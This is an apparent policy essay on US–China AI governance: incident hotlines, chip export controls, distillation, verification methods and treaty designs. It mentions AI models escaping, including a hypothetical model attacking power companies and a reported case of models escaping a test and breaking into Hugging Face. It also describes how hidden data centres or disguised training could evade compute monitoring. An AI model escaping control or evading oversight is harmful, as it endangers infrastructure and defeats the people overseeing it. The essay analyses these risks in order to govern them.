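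If a Chinese company's model escaped and began breaking into American power companies, Washington might take it for a deliberate attack. Through an incident channel, Beijing could quickly explain what had happened and help American engineers stop the model. But Beijing would have to admit a serious failure and reveal something about what the model could do, so it might wait until it was sure that Washington would find out anyway.

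Clear rules could reduce that temptation, but the two governments have published none. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The public details are therefore sparser than those for the Cold War hotline, to which some people compare the channel. The Soviet–American memorandum of June 1963 specified the cable's route, a backup radio link and the teleprinters at each end. Even a well-specified channel fails if one side won't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

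Some people in Beijing seem to want firmer rules. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue in November will discuss"), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators and sets out three aims for November. The two countries would define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report them. They would also bring more countries' views into the discussion. A penalty for failing to report would go beyond anything American officials have proposed in public. But the commentary is unsigned, so it is weak evidence of China's official position.

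American aims are more modest. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

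Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on the role of humans in military uses of AI, but his descriptions of the agreement varied, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a major operation without a human involved.

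A rule that a human must take part in every military decision would bar drones from choosing their own targets. If a human only had to take part in launching a major operation, a commander could order an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose targets for the rest of the day. The weaker rule would constrain the United States little, and it fits better with American opposition to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024.

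China's published account doesn't settle which version is right. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua mentions no agreement on military decisions. Xi may well have agreed to this in conversation, since it is close to what he said in public, but so far the evidence for an agreement is Bessent's statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

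| Point | American account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | Published | Published | Written by both, unsigned |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Published | Published | Written by both |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Published | Published | Written by both, without operating rules |
| "Super intelligence" as the agreed name | Published | Uses "AI" | Written by one side |
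| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech | No equivalent statement | Announced by one side |
| Humans in major military actions, November 2026 | Bessent's interview | General call for human control | Reported by one side |

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. Neither government appears to have announced by 5 December that it had. Officials may have counted their conversations at the Shenzhen summit as the session, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. But in a Caixin essay on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the session as scheduled for that month.

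The incident channel and the dialogue are still worth having. They have survived a trade dispute and each government's accusations about the other's AI companies. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The two militaries also plan a memorandum on crisis communications. If those contacts become routine, they could outlast the two presidents' friendship, as Keohane would expect of a working regime.

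None of this limits what a company may build. Abiri points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and thinks the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He sees American policy as the obstacle. The two governments also have not agreed to keep the most capable AI from everyone else, the kind of collusion between rivals that Coe and Vaynman found behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China would have trouble joining such an agreement while its companies publish their models and its diplomats promise technology to poorer countries. Its foreign ministry also insists that the UN be the main channel for AI governance, with the American talks alongside it (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

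### How a network becomes a weapon

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that many global networks have a few central hubs, and that the states in charge of those hubs gain power over everyone who uses them. They explained how this power lets a state coerce others without a treaty or an army. Economists and many liberal theorists had expected trade and finance to make countries depend on one another fairly evenly.

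If the banks of a hundred countries, including Iran, all deal with each other directly and one government cuts its banks' links with Iran, Iran still has 98 partners. But if every payment passes through one clearing centre, the government that controls the centre can cut Iran off from all the others with a single order. Such a centre can emerge without anyone planning it as a weapon, because banks save money by joining the network that other banks already use, so the largest network grows larger.

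Whoever controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries most banks' international payment messages. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained data from SWIFT to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European rules and heavy American pressure, which made it much harder for Iran to collect payment for its oil.

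To coerce others through a hub on its territory, a state needs laws that let officials give orders to the companies that run the hub, and agencies competent to use those laws. Its targets must also find the hub hard to replace. Farrell and Newman warned that countries that fear such coercion will try to build networks that avoid the hub, so a state that uses its power often may eventually have less of it.

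### Chips

Advanced chips fit the theory well. The American company Nvidia designs most leading AI chips. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most advanced chips and many chipmaking tools to China. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology or software, which nearly all advanced factories use. The Netherlands and Japan added their own restrictions in 2023.

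US policy on chip sales to China has been inconsistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. That summer it allowed them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. According to AsiaOne, the new steps cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Renting had been a legal way around the sales limits. On 24 November Caixin reported that Washington had blacklisted Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies, one of them linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The Shenzhen meeting left the dispute over AI chips unresolved (Ng, 2026,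 *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip that China could buy under licence.

The controls have probably contributed to a wide gap in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that a leading Chinese data centre has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. At that ratio, a training run that took a month at the American site would take about fourteen months at the Chinese one. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

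Comparing two data centres is an imperfect way to measure the gap between the two countries. A Chinese developer can divide its work among several sites, rent chips abroad until the new rules stop it, or find methods that need less computation. Still, a gap anywhere near that size would affect bargaining. If both countries accepted the same cap on the size of a training run, it could constrain American companies immediately while Chinese companies were still years from reaching it. Beijing might favour the cap for that reason, and Washington would want something in return for accepting it.

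### Distillation

A company that can't buy enough chips can save computation through distillation, which means sending a large number of questions to a stronger model and training its own model to imitate the answers. Companies commonly use the technique to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own systems. Chip controls do little to stop it, because a foreign developer only needs access to another company's product.

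OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. Distillation is not itself illegal, though both companies forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

It is hard to establish how much of China's progress depends on distillation, because American companies have a motive to exaggerate its role and Chinese companies have a motive to play it down. Distillation is unlikely to explain all of the progress, since a developer still needs capable engineers, its own data and considerable computing power to make good use of another model's answers.

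Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, makes control of models harder to use as leverage than control of payments. SWIFT becomes more powerful as more banks join it, and a bank can't learn to replace SWIFT by sending messages through it. An AI company that sells access abroad earns money and makes foreign customers dependent, but each customer can also collect outputs to train a cheaper rival. Washington therefore has some reason to restrict access even when no one has misused a model.

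### The June 2026 order

In early summer 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), describes the episode. The administration also kept OpenAI from releasing its newest model, GPT-5.6, to the public, but later lifted both restrictions.

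The order took effect far more easily than a treaty could have. Customers use Mythos over the internet, on computers that Anthropic controls, so Washington needed only Anthropic's cooperation and no inspectors.

But the order restricted who could use the models and left the company free to train stronger ones. Cutting off foreign users might keep a dangerous hacking tool from criminals abroad, but it would not prevent an accident in an American laboratory or stop an American user, or the model itself, from attacking foreign networks.

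The episode is close to the opposite of Ikenberry's strategic restraint. Allied governments had only just received access when Washington withdrew it, and they had no vote or right of appeal. Lifting the order reduced the damage, but allies now have to treat promises of access as less reliable than before, because the same officials could impose the order again.

Washington can reasonably reply that it has to act within days when a model might help people attack power grids, and that consulting fifteen governments could leak the information it wants to protect. Emergency powers can still have limits. The government could publish the kinds of danger that justify cutting off access, let trusted allied agencies keep access while it investigates, and give the others reasons within a fixed period. Allies would value such rules because they would limit American freedom of action somewhat.

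### What middle powers can do about it

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI advances and on what they call the "frontier premium", meaning how large a gap separates the leading systems from cheaper substitutes such as open-source models. Combining the two variables gives four scenarios. They describe Chokepoint World as having fast progress and a large gap. In the table, the positions of the other three are inferred from their names and the two variables, and the last column is an inference about American power.

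| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What American control of access would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | A great deal, because others can neither catch up nor do without |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | A great deal at first, but others have time to build substitutes |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Little, since cheap models are nearly as good |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Very little |

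In Chokepoint World, a few companies build systems that others can't easily copy. The companies find ways to prevent distillation, and American chip controls hold. The national security agencies then push to restrict models whose military and hacking abilities far exceed those of Mythos. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see the beginnings of this world in the June order. They expect allies to lobby for different levels of access, and the world to divide into countries that have advanced AI and countries that don't.

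AI progress is currently fast, and the difference in computing power suggests that the gap between the US and China could widen. But distillation and freely published Chinese models help keep it small. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that the pace of progress and the size of the gap are linked, because methods that need huge amounts of computation could both speed up progress and increase the leader's advantage.

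They recommend that middle powers look for a chokepoint of their own, because having one would help in almost every scenario, especially those that threaten them most. The Netherlands has one in ASML's machines. A country that supplies something American laboratories can't do without has less reason to fear a repeat of what happened in June. The advice is sound for each government, but if many follow it, they will have more ways to threaten each other without any new rules about when they may do so.

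China has already used such a chokepoint to win a concession from Washington. It dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it threatened much wider controls on them. Washington then suspended for a year a new rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted ones, and Beijing suspended the wider controls in return. According to the Associated Press, the White House was still trying in September 2026 to get shipments back to "appropriate levels".

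### Enforcement or substitutes

Pressure can enforce a rule only if the target knows what it must do to avoid punishment and believes that doing so will work. American chip controls don't currently work that way. They are meant to keep China behind, so a Chinese laboratory that let foreign experts test its models would get no more chips than one that refused. Washington also adjusts the controls as part of trade negotiations or in exchange for a share of Nvidia's revenue, which gives Chinese companies little reason to think that safer conduct would bring relief.

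China is meanwhile building substitutes. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, though he thought those were probably many years behind. They can still be useful for running finished models, which is easier than training new ones. A company that has adapted its software to Chinese chips will also find it easier to buy more of them, and American licences will matter less to it each year.

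Beijing might have pursued self-sufficiency in chips without American controls, since it announced that aim well before 2022. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have rejected as inferior. They also kept those companies short of computing power for several years. This delay may be valuable if governments use it to agree on rules, but so far the United States has mostly used it to stay ahead. Bessent told CNBC that the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

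Allies can't quickly build a rival to Nvidia or Anthropic, and most will probably accept American conditions for now. The substitute most readily available to them is a Chinese model that they can download and run on their own computers. It may be less capable, but no foreign government can switch it off, which is a considerable attraction after June. This creates a problem for American influence and also for safety, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded model from a criminal, even if its developer later discovers that it is dangerous.

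## Designs for binding AI rules and the conditions they need

American control of chips and AI models can delay a rival, but so far it has not given any government a reason to accept a limit on its AI development. Researchers have used simple mathematical models to work out when a government would have one. Others have drafted agreements in enough detail to show where they might fail.

### Why developers trade safety for speed

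*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random skill level between zero and a maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, because precautions take time, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

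A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others will do. When no team knows any team's skill, including its own, that level is the maximum skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1. With a maximum skill of 1, two bitter rivals choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five bitter rivals choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent. The table applies the model's formulas to these cases and to teams that know more about skill levels.

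| Teams and enmity | No team knows any skill level | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in these cases. But more teams don't raise it when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

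Transparency measures could make the race worse if two governments tell each other how advanced their AI is without agreeing on any limit. A team that learns it is weak can win only by dropping precautions, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind will drop them too. An inspector's report that a site is complying is less likely to worsen the race than a report on what its models can do.

The model also shows why an agreement would be attractive but fragile. Two bitter rivals that race can each expect a payoff of 0.25. If both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning safely, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one secretly lowers its safety to about 0.82 while the other maintains full precautions, the cheat can expect about 0.54 and the honest team only 0.33. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the name for this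 problem, the prisoner's dilemma, to describe the AI companies' situation.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that everyone knows how risky each choice is. In practice, precautions sometimes make a product better, a company in third place can still cause a disaster, and experts disagree widely about the risk.

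### When cheating pays

Suppose a government gains 20 by secretly breaking an AI treaty. If the other parties catch it, it keeps the gain but loses 50 to sanctions and retaliation. If the chance of detection is 40 percent, the expected penalty is 20, which equals the gain. Above 40 percent, the government does better by complying.

If the gain is 100, no chance of detection is enough. A government that is certain to get caught still comes out 50 ahead.

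Belief in a decisive AI advantage therefore undermines treaties. A government that expects the first very powerful AI to put its owner permanently ahead thinks it has 100 to gain, or far more. It may also expect a smaller penalty, since a country that dominated the world would have little to fear from sanctions. The belief can have this effect even if it is false. A government that doesn't hold it but suspects that its rival does will expect the rival to cheat, and will have a reason to cheat first.

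The calculation changes if the other parties can catch a cheat early enough to take the gain away.

| Gain from cheating | Detection needed if the cheat keeps the gain | Detection needed if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 29% |
| 100 | No chance is enough | 67% |

Inspectors who discover a secret training run in its second week can therefore do something that better inspectors arriving a year later cannot.

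Whether a government cheats also depends on how dangerous it thinks the secret project is. If it sees a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which its country would lose 1,000, it expects a net loss of 10 despite the prize of 100, and should leave the project alone even if nobody would ever find out. If it puts the chance at 5 percent, it expects to gain 45. Small disagreements about risk can therefore determine whether a treaty needs strong enforcement or almost none.

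### What inspectors could check now

Most proposals limit the computing operations in a training run and try to keep track of the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with such a rule. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

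Governments could start soonest with the methods that rely on people, since a whistleblower needs no new technology. Nobody knows how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

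Inspectors could also begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras right away if governments let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Most of the other methods the paper reviews need years of development. One example is rerunning part of a training job to confirm that a company described it honestly, which requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code.

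It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports 95 percent accuracy at recognising AI training when operators cooperate, but notes that power data alone can't distinguish training from other work, such as a climate simulation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested detection on deliberately disguised training and reached 98.2 percent accuracy overall, but only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest cases. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record all of a data centre's traffic in a form both sides could trust, but the design is still schematic.

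Hidden data centres are the most serious gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals and finds that they concentrate on stopping violations at monitored sites. Tracking new chips looks feasible because production depends on TSMC, ASML and just three makers of the necessary memory. Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI identified the facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

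Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Real training runs use perhaps half of the chips' full speed. At that rate, a hidden site just too small to find reliably could break a cap of 10²⁴ operations in two to three days, but would need about eight months to break a cap of 10²⁶. A lower cap covers more of the systems that might be dangerous, but gives inspectors far less time to catch anyone who breaks it.

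### Sharing control with allies

One proposal would have the United States lead a joint AI project and give its allies a real say in it. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, bases this proposal on Intelsat in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. Washington had the technology to go ahead alone, but it wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union and goodwill in developing countries.

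The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent, so nothing passed without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent, which it could get only with some European support. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after sixty days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. The United States promised to renegotiate later in return for early control, and the agreement that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40 percent. The arrangement was a small example of the bargain Ikenberry described.

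Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively applies this to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Releasing a model would take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders.

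A voting rule can't stop a government from seizing the computers on its own territory, and half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. The proposal therefore gives the leaders of every founder access to switches that can shut the data centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and unlocking it would take six founders. If engineers can make these safeguards work and an American president accepts them, they would be much firmer constraints than the promises of access that the United States broke in June 2026.

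Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Other countries that stopped such training would get cheap access, a share of the profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that continued would lose all AI-related trade with members.

The weakness of this design is that it limits everyone except the project, which would carry out larger training runs than companies otherwise would and eventually build superintelligence. China could join later but would not be a founder. Forethought hopes a bigger lead would let the project slow down at dangerous moments. That is possible, and in the race model fewer teams usually mean less risk. But enmity raises the risk in the same model, and China would have good reason to fear a monopoly that Washington largely controlled.

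### Starting with Washington and Beijing

The most detailed design for an outright limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think superintelligence would probably kill everyone if anybody built it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an executive council that would begin with two members, the United States and China. Other states would join the agreement, and the council could add members.

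Their draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than developers used for several openly published models in 2025. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, so each country could block the other's. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and move it to a monitored facility.

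The draft also restricts research, which is its most intrusive feature. Sixteen H100s need about a week to carry out 10²² operations and about two years for 10²⁴, so an unmonitored cluster poses little threat today. But Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a result that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about nine days on those 16 chips. Inspectors would therefore interview researchers and track where they work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could also search the code of monitored training runs for new methods that a laboratory might have developed secretly elsewhere. A few people working on ordinary computers would still be very hard to catch.

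The United States and China would each have a veto, because changing the rules or carrying out a surprise inspection requires the council's consensus. Either country could therefore refuse an inspection of its own site. The draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence services to make up for this. If a country appears to be building superintelligence, the others can escalate from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, to military attack. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The others could still attack it afterwards if it resumed work on superintelligence.

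States outside the agreement would lose access to advanced chips, while members would get security and supervised use of existing AI. These terms are harsher than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's but more equal, because the two leading powers would be under the same cap as everyone else.

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for this doesn't exist, and they propose smaller steps towards it, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. The argument for such a treaty is also less complete than the argument for the danger. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that inspired the draft, argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the book argues far less fully that a treaty is the best way to prevent this, or that governments must adopt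 one now. The draft explains the choice of a treaty more fully, and argues that governments should act now because chips are spreading and training is getting cheaper, both of which make limits harder to verify.

### Middle powers first

In Forethought's 2026 proposal, a small group of democracies would form a coalition before approaching Washington, so that they could bargain as a bloc. This step could become a separate design, and Carney's proposed technology stability body could host the coalition.

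These countries have something to bargain with. In the satellite negotiations, the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. Today a coalition could threaten to withhold ASML's machines, close its markets to untested models or build its own frontier developer, as Europe did in aircraft with Airbus.

Forethought concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely now, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed superintelligence was close and feared losing all control over their future. However, a coalition that cut off chip equipment would harm an industry its own economies depend on, and the fate of the shipping plan suggests how Washington might respond. The most important factories are also in Taiwan, which relies on American protection.

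Without any of this, the members could still share tests and incident reports and refuse to buy untested models. But a limit on frontier AI is a weakest-link good, so it would still need the United States and China to take part.

### A narrow binding core

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) proposes keeping governments' obligations to a minimum. A binding agreement would cover only the loss of human control over frontier systems and the use of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on tests and incident reports, and national governments would decide everything else, including rules on content, data and industry.

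The binding part would apply only to models that used at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations in training and had shown capabilities well beyond earlier systems. The lower figure is ten times the European Union's threshold. Because the obligations depend on what a system can do, they would apply equally to American, Chinese and European developers. Stauffacher thinks this makes them negotiable between rivals. A high threshold is also easier to police, as the hidden data centre showed. But more efficient training methods might produce dangerous systems well below the threshold, so Stauffacher wants the UN's scientific panel to review it regularly.

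His precedent is the post-2008 banking reform, in which governments agreed on stricter standards only for banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system. This supports his argument for narrow rules more than his hope of making them binding, because the banking standards don't bind states either. The UN panel is also a slightly odd custodian for rules that cover military harm, since its mandate excludes military AI.

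Stauffacher's best argument is that most other countries will reject any binding rule that looks like an attempt by the leaders in AI to stop them from catching up. He would pair the limits with shared regional computing centres, development finance and help in adapting open models. He wants this support to arrive early, because many poorer countries feel that the Non-Proliferation Treaty never delivered the technology it promised. Support for open models is in some tension with the limits, because an open model that crossed the threshold would be impossible to recall. The paper also covers access in much more detail than how to detect cheating.

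The table compares the four designs. The middle-power row is partly inferred, since that design exists only in outline.

| Design | Who must join | Who restrains whom | How members detect a breach | What outsiders gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led project | The United States and allies, several of them suppliers to its chip industry | Allies restrain Washington on major decisions, and the project restrains everyone else | Shared control of data centres and model files | Access, profits and a promise to respect their sovereignty |
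| US–China core | Both powers, then nearly every country | Each restrains the other, and both restrain the rest | Chip registers, inspectors, whistleblowers and spies | Security and supervised AI if they join, sanctions or worse if they don't |
| Middle powers first | Makers of chip equipment and countries with large markets | Suppliers and buyers restrain American and Chinese companies | Tests before sale and companies' reports | Shared tests and incident reports |
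| Narrow core | The home states of frontier developers and most other countries | Common rules restrain the largest developers | Mostly undecided | Open models, computing power and development aid |

Only the US–China core and the narrow core would put both leading powers under the same limit. Of the four designs, the American-led project would probably win support in Washington most easily, because the United States would give up the least.

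### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals may restrain each other without any agreement. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominating its rivals through AI, they would sabotage its project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back from seeking such dominance.

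In the compliance example, sabotage has one clear advantage over sanctions. A penalty of 50 doesn't deter a state that expects to keep a gain of 100, but a successful attack removes the gain. Deterrence by sabotage also doesn't require states to sign an agreement, and China could still attack a data centre whatever the result of an American election.

But the attacker has to know which data centre to strike and when. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but a training run that is about to produce a decisive advantage may look much like one that isn't. A government could therefore strike too late to prevent that advantage, or start a war over an ordinary commercial model. Companies can also spread training over many sites or keep copies of a model where bombs can't reach them. Smaller countries get no say, and the threat of attack does little to prevent an accident with a system that neither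 power was worried about.

Scher and colleagues' draft would keep the threat of attack but set rules for its use. Except in an emergency, a government would have to try other measures first and state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against a measured strike. That promise is hard to believe if the data centre is in Texas or Inner Mongolia. But the treaty's registers and inspections could at least reduce false alarms, making deterrence safer even if each side kept its missiles as the final guarantee.

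### Preparing before a crisis

Some of the people building frontier AI now want the tools that a limit on its development would require. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems design their successors (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names by early August.

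The letter's signatories don't yet ask anyone to slow down. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly do so alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals, and that the laboratories want a neutral check that holds everyone to the same rules at the same time. The companies are describing a prisoner's dilemma. Signing was easy, since the letter sets no threshold that any company would have to respect. Still, companies that expect to need a common limit have a reason to let inspectors practise on their data centres, and Baker and colleagues list such pilot programmes among the work that verification needs.

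Governments have so far shown less urgency. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026), which advised preparing for a crisis, argues that the consequences of inaction may have to become too serious to ignore before rapid progress is possible. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis and the September 11 attacks, after which even rival powers cooperated fairly quickly. Forethought, like Scher and colleagues, says it published detailed designs so that leaders would have something ready if opinion suddenly changed.

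In the compliance example, a crisis could discourage cheating that inspectors cannot prevent, by persuading a government that its own secret project is as likely to hurt it as to help it. But much depends on the kind of crisis. If an American and a Chinese model both escaped and caused damage at home, each government would have reason to fear the technology. The two governments might blame each other if the damage crossed a border, and enmity raises the risk in the race model. After Hiroshima, Washington proposed the Baruch Plan while Stalin committed himself to building a bomb.
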